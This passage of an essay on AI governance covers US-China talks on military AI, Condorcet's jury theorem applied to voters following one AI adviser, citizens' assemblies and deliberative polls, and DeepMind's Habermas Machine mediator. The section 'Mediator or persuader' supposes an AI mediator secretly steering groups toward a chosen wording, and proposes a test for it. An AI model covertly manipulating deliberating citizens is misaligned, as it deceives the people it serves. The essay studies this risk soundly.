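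Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum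 Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but this report is weak evidence that either country has accepted a limit on development. It is also unclear whether the dialogue's separate round planned for November took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Neither country can easily check whether the other keeps humans involved in military decisions, because the software that recommends a strike could also carry it out, and satellite images can't show which happened. The promise therefore depends on trust, which is partly personal. Trump spoke in Shenzhen of his "very special relationship" with Xi and said that they would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Friendship between leaders may be enough to begin cooperation in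 an assurance game, but it will not reassure Chinese generals planning for the next American president.

Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's remote use of advanced chips, and China objected. Amodei supports such controls alongside a slowdown at home, and Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the race model, such controls can raise or lower safety. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If export controls widen the lead to 0.5 but the dispute raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.63. If enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises to 1. The controls therefore make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion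 than they increase enmity. The advisers who have to estimate both effects are the ones Kahneman and Renshon thought most prone to misjudge a rival.

Like the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, the incident channel requires less of either side, but it is useful only if the governments have reports to send. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the countries allow. But either government can require its own companies to report incidents without waiting for the other to agree.

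## Whether public deliberation improves collective judgement

A government that can act on AI without waiting for its rivals could ask its citizens what to do. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that gives a reason to expect a good answer, even if none of the citizens is an expert. The theorem depends on people making different mistakes, which is less likely if they all consult the same AI system.

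### One adviser for every voter

Suppose 101 voters have to decide whether an AI system is safe to release. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. On average about 61 will be right, and the number rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If all 101 voters instead follow one AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, each voter becomes much more accurate. But the majority is now wrong whenever the adviser is, so the risk of a wrong decision rises from 2% to 10%.

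Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of which is right whatever the group decides. It also assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Finally, it assumes that voters' errors are independent, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same misleading evidence.

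Most voters would follow an adviser only some of the time. Suppose each voter copies the adviser with probability *π* and otherwise decides alone, with a 60% chance of being right. A voter is then right with probability *π* + 0.6(1 − *π*) when the adviser is right, and 0.6(1 − *π*) when it is wrong. The table shows how often the majority is right if the adviser is right 90% of the time.

| Chance that each voter copies the adviser | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
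|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 93% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A little copying helps the smaller group slightly, because the adviser knows more than the voters. But if voters copy the adviser more than one time in six, each of them is more likely to be wrong than right when the adviser is wrong, and adding voters then makes the majority less reliable.

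It would be hard to notice voters copying an adviser one time in six. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the adviser is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two voters' answers is *π*², where *π* is the probability that a voter copies the adviser. When *π* is one in six, the correlation is only about 0.03.

Voters could consult several AI systems, but this helps only if the systems make different mistakes. Three independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time would all be wrong at once one time in 1,000. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that real AI advisers are rarely independent, so they may agree on a wrong answer more often than that. Even a reliable panel will often have some disagreement. In their model, a panel of 20 independent advisers that are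 each right 90% of the time almost always has a correct majority, yet at least two members dissent about 61% of the time.

People who deliberate also share evidence, which can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose a briefing is sound 19 times in 20, when it raises each member's accuracy to 75%, and misleading the rest of the time, when it lowers their accuracy to 40%. Each member is then right about 73% of the time, but a majority of 101 members is right only about 95% of the time, down from 98% without the briefing.

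That comparison is too favourable to people who don't deliberate, because real voters already share mistakes they picked up from party leaders and the news. On factual questions, discussion can also correct errors that averaging would leave in place. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had some of them discuss the answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

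### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss an issue before giving a judgement. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss university, held one in November 2025 and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of them, giving better odds to groups that had too few volunteers. The weighting only partly corrected the imbalance. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who replied, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly. Weighting also cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how strongly people feel about AI.

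The next step is the briefing, which should give the best case for each option. The Swiss members heard from an AI professor, a representative of a science-policy group and two members of parliament from different parties. In a deliberative poll, a type of mini-public developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers supply balanced written material and participants question experts who disagree.

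Members then talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps a few people from dominating. Stanford University's online platform does part of this job by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who have been silent and intervening when someone is abusive. Some experts still think people deliberate better in person, according to Democracy Technologies.

Finally, the members give their judgement. The Swiss assembly wrote proposals and voted on them. In a deliberative poll, each participant answers the same questions before and after the discussion, so the organisers can measure how opinions changed. The group is not asked for a joint verdict.

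### When discussion makes people more extreme

Cass Sunstein has warned that people who lean the same way often become more extreme when they talk to each other, which psychologists call group polarisation. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they want to seem at least as committed as everyone else.

In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave anonymously afterwards.

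Fishkin's polls tend to have the opposite effect. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) summarises research in which participants learned about the issue, often changed their minds substantially and sometimes moved closer to their political opponents. In the American polls it analyses, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by a modest 0.31 points on an 11-point scale.

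The two sets of results come from groups that were set up differently. Sunstein's groups were like-minded, had no balanced briefing or trained facilitator, and tried to reach a joint decision. Fishkin's groups are politically mixed, have a briefing and a moderator, and do not require their members to agree. Answering privately is not enough to prevent polarisation, since Sunstein's Colorado participants also did so.

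Kim Strandberg and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in Finland with groups of people who already agreed about the status of the Swedish language there. Groups that talked freely became more extreme, while groups with a facilitator and rules for discussion did not. This finding is useful to bodies that cannot choose their members by lot, such as an AI company's safety committee.

Less disagreement does not prove better judgement, because both sides could be converging on a mistake. Gains in participants' knowledge are stronger evidence, but they cover only the facts the organisers chose to test.

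### Debates about genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Anyone could take part. There were more than 600 local meetings, and the organisers received about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of those who answered said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

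The organisers suspected that an open debate would attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 members of the public who were not already involved in the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject and then met again. They began less hostile and less certain than the people at the open meetings. By the end they were more worried about the risks, but also saw more possible benefits for medicine and poor countries.

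A representative survey run by independent evaluators found that just over a third of Britons opposed GM food and about one in eight supported it, with many undecided. The open debate had therefore exaggerated how strongly people objected, though it correctly showed that opponents outnumbered supporters. An open consultation on AI today would have the same problem, and one person with a chatbot could submit hundreds of plausible responses.

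The debate's effect on policy is hard to trace. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. The manufacturer soon abandoned the maize, blaming those conditions.

Denmark gave citizens a more regular role. From 1987 its publicly funded Board of Technology held consensus conferences, each with about 15 lay people. The participants prepared over two weekends, chose the questions, cross-examined experts in public and wrote a report for parliament. After the 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a national research programme. Other pressures may have contributed, but the citizens' report reached legislators while they were still deciding. The government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and a foundation took over its work.

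### What people have concluded about AI

The largest deliberations on AI have been forums that Meta held with Stanford. In one, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend in October 2023 discussing how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the participants' answers before and after the discussions.

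| Share who agreed, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Chatbots will make people less lonely | 48% → 49% | 31% → 39% | 44% → 54% | 40% → 46% |
| A chatbot should disclose that it is a bot in every reply | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
| A chatbot may use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |

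Participants came to think better of AI but became less willing to let companies use their data secretly. After discussion, constant reminders that a chatbot is a machine also seemed less useful to them. These reminders had been the most popular disclosure option among Americans before the event, so a legislator relying on an ordinary poll might have required something that people stopped wanting once they thought about it.

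Some of these opinions might have changed anyway, so the organisers also surveyed 1,108 people who did not deliberate. The participants were not a pure random sample. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its volunteer panels, and only about a third were interested in taking part. Weighting the results by age and education cannot remove every difference between people who wanted to take part and people who didn't.

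Meta held another forum in October 2024, with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025 Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash joined Meta in sponsoring a forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final action.

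Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants preferred but does not name any product or policy that the company changed as a result, so it is unclear whether the forum had any effect.

Stanford also ran a deliberative poll in October 2025 on a real law, Colorado's act regulating algorithms that make decisions about people's jobs, housing and healthcare. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. A legislature can use this kind of poll more directly, because participants judge proposals it could amend.

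Anthropic tried another method, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed statements and voted on each other's, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disabled people's rights to the instructions for its commercial models. This is a rare case of public input having a clear effect on a product, although the participants received no briefing and had no discussion with each other.

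Citizens' assemblies have concentrated on AI's effects on everyday life. In Ireland, 24 people studied AI in healthcare from September to December 2024 and called for strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Its members reported thinking better of AI at the end, as the Meta participants did, whereas the recruited Britons had become more worried about GM crops. Deliberation evidently does not always shift opinion about new technologies in the same direction.

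In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself, but they did not propose how to do so. They may have thought other problems were more urgent, or found it easier to write proposals about schools and copyright in four days. An organiser who wants a judgement on losing control of AI should probably make that the assembly's only subject.

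Much of the activity in 2026 has been calls for citizens' assemblies. Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI called for one in its first report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026, when its vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the recommendations of 99 people who met for a day in Edinburgh in spring 2026.

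### The Habermas Machine

Human facilitators are expensive, and each can help only a few people at a time. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore built an AI mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the results of their experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

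Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and another predicts how much each member would endorse each draft. The system shows the group the draft with the best predicted support. Members criticise it, and the system writes a revised statement.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. The lead is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. Tessler and colleagues (2024) found that groups became less divided after using the AI mediator, but people who only read each other's opinions did not.

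*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the AI's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minorities extra weight. The extra weight may make a statement fairer to people who would otherwise lose, but a minister who reads it could overestimate how many people hold the minority view. Publishing the members' votes beside the statement would prevent that mistake.

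### Mediator or persuader

The lead researcher, Michael Henry Tessler, said the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). The model avoids some human biases because it has no personal ties to group members, does not get tired, and processes shy members' opinions as fully as confident members'. But it was trained to maximise the group's approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is vague.

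A mediator can also influence a group by choosing between drafts that everyone would approve. Suppose five people discuss whether companies should test AI models before release. All five would approve either a statement calling for "independent tests" or one calling for "rigorous tests", which a company could run on its own models. Whoever controls the mediator can pick the second, and the group may never notice that it has given up independent testing.

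Critics also question the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. If two members disagree because one fears unemployment and the other needs a new drug, a statement they can both sign may hide the choice a government has to make. A mediator could instead describe the disagreement precisely and let the members vote on it.

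*DeliberationBench* offers some evidence about which parts of public deliberation AI can replace. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots about policies from four earlier deliberative polls. The chatbots were not instructed to persuade. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, which suggests that much of the change in a deliberative poll comes from hearing information and arguments. However, the chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans as the polls had, perhaps because people need to meet their opponents for that to happen.

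This comparison is limited because the chats lasted about ten minutes and took place years after some of the polls. Also, more than half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, a subject in which chatbot makers have a stake.

To test directly whether a mediator persuades people, researchers could give two versions of it the same opinions and secretly instruct one version to favour stricter rules. If groups using that version came to want stricter rules without noticing anything odd, a mediator could be used to persuade people. Until someone runs such a test, an assembly that uses AI should let members write or amend the final text themselves. The Swiss members did this on a large screen, without help from AI.

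*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI. An assembly on AI that used an AI mediator could therefore lose the sceptics it most needs to hear from.

### Four objections to mini-publics

Critics object that a few dozen people cannot represent millions. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after deliberating, a random group of 40 would still fail to produce a majority for it about 13% of the time. With 400 people, this would almost never happen. A group of 40 is therefore better suited to producing proposals than to measuring how many people would support them. A government could put the group's proposals to a larger deliberative poll.

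AI mediators could let much larger groups deliberate, because they can summarise thousands of opinions. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so human attention remains the limit. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. This would save time, but people would not hear the arguments themselves and might adopt their representative's conclusion by cognitive surrender. If most representatives ran on the same model, they would also share errors, as in Condorcet's problem.

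A more serious objection is that whoever writes the briefing can mislead every member at once. Meta's 2023 forum had an advisory committee check the material for balance, but the agenda covered how chatbots should treat their users, not whether companies should build more powerful models. Balancing the briefing could not correct that omission. Organisers can reduce this power by having opponents write competing briefings and by letting members add questions and call their own witnesses, as the Danish panels could.

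Mini-publics deliberate quickly, but the whole process can also seem too slow for AI. The Swiss assembly met for four days and the 2023 Meta forum for two, but a government might need a year to commission an assembly and receive its report. Most of that time would go on commissioning, recruitment and writing up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year. The Swiss members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". A government could recruit a panel in advance and call it together within weeks of an incident. It could also ask about choices that don't depend on the latest model, such as who should have the power to order a shutdown.

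Governments can still ignore what citizens recommend. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he later rejected three of the 149 outright and his government weakened many others. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, a parliamentary committee examined its work, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An assembly is harder to ignore when politicians have committed in advance to a next step.

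A law that forced governments to follow a citizens' assembly's recommendations would go too far, because 40 unelected people can make mistakes, especially if they are poorly briefed. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community chose a middle course in 2019. It set up a permanent citizens' council that can call assemblies, and parliament must respond to their recommendations and explain any it rejects. A similar duty in AI policy would make a minister who rejected mandatory independent testing explain why, and a later assembly could ask whether that reason still held after the next model was released.
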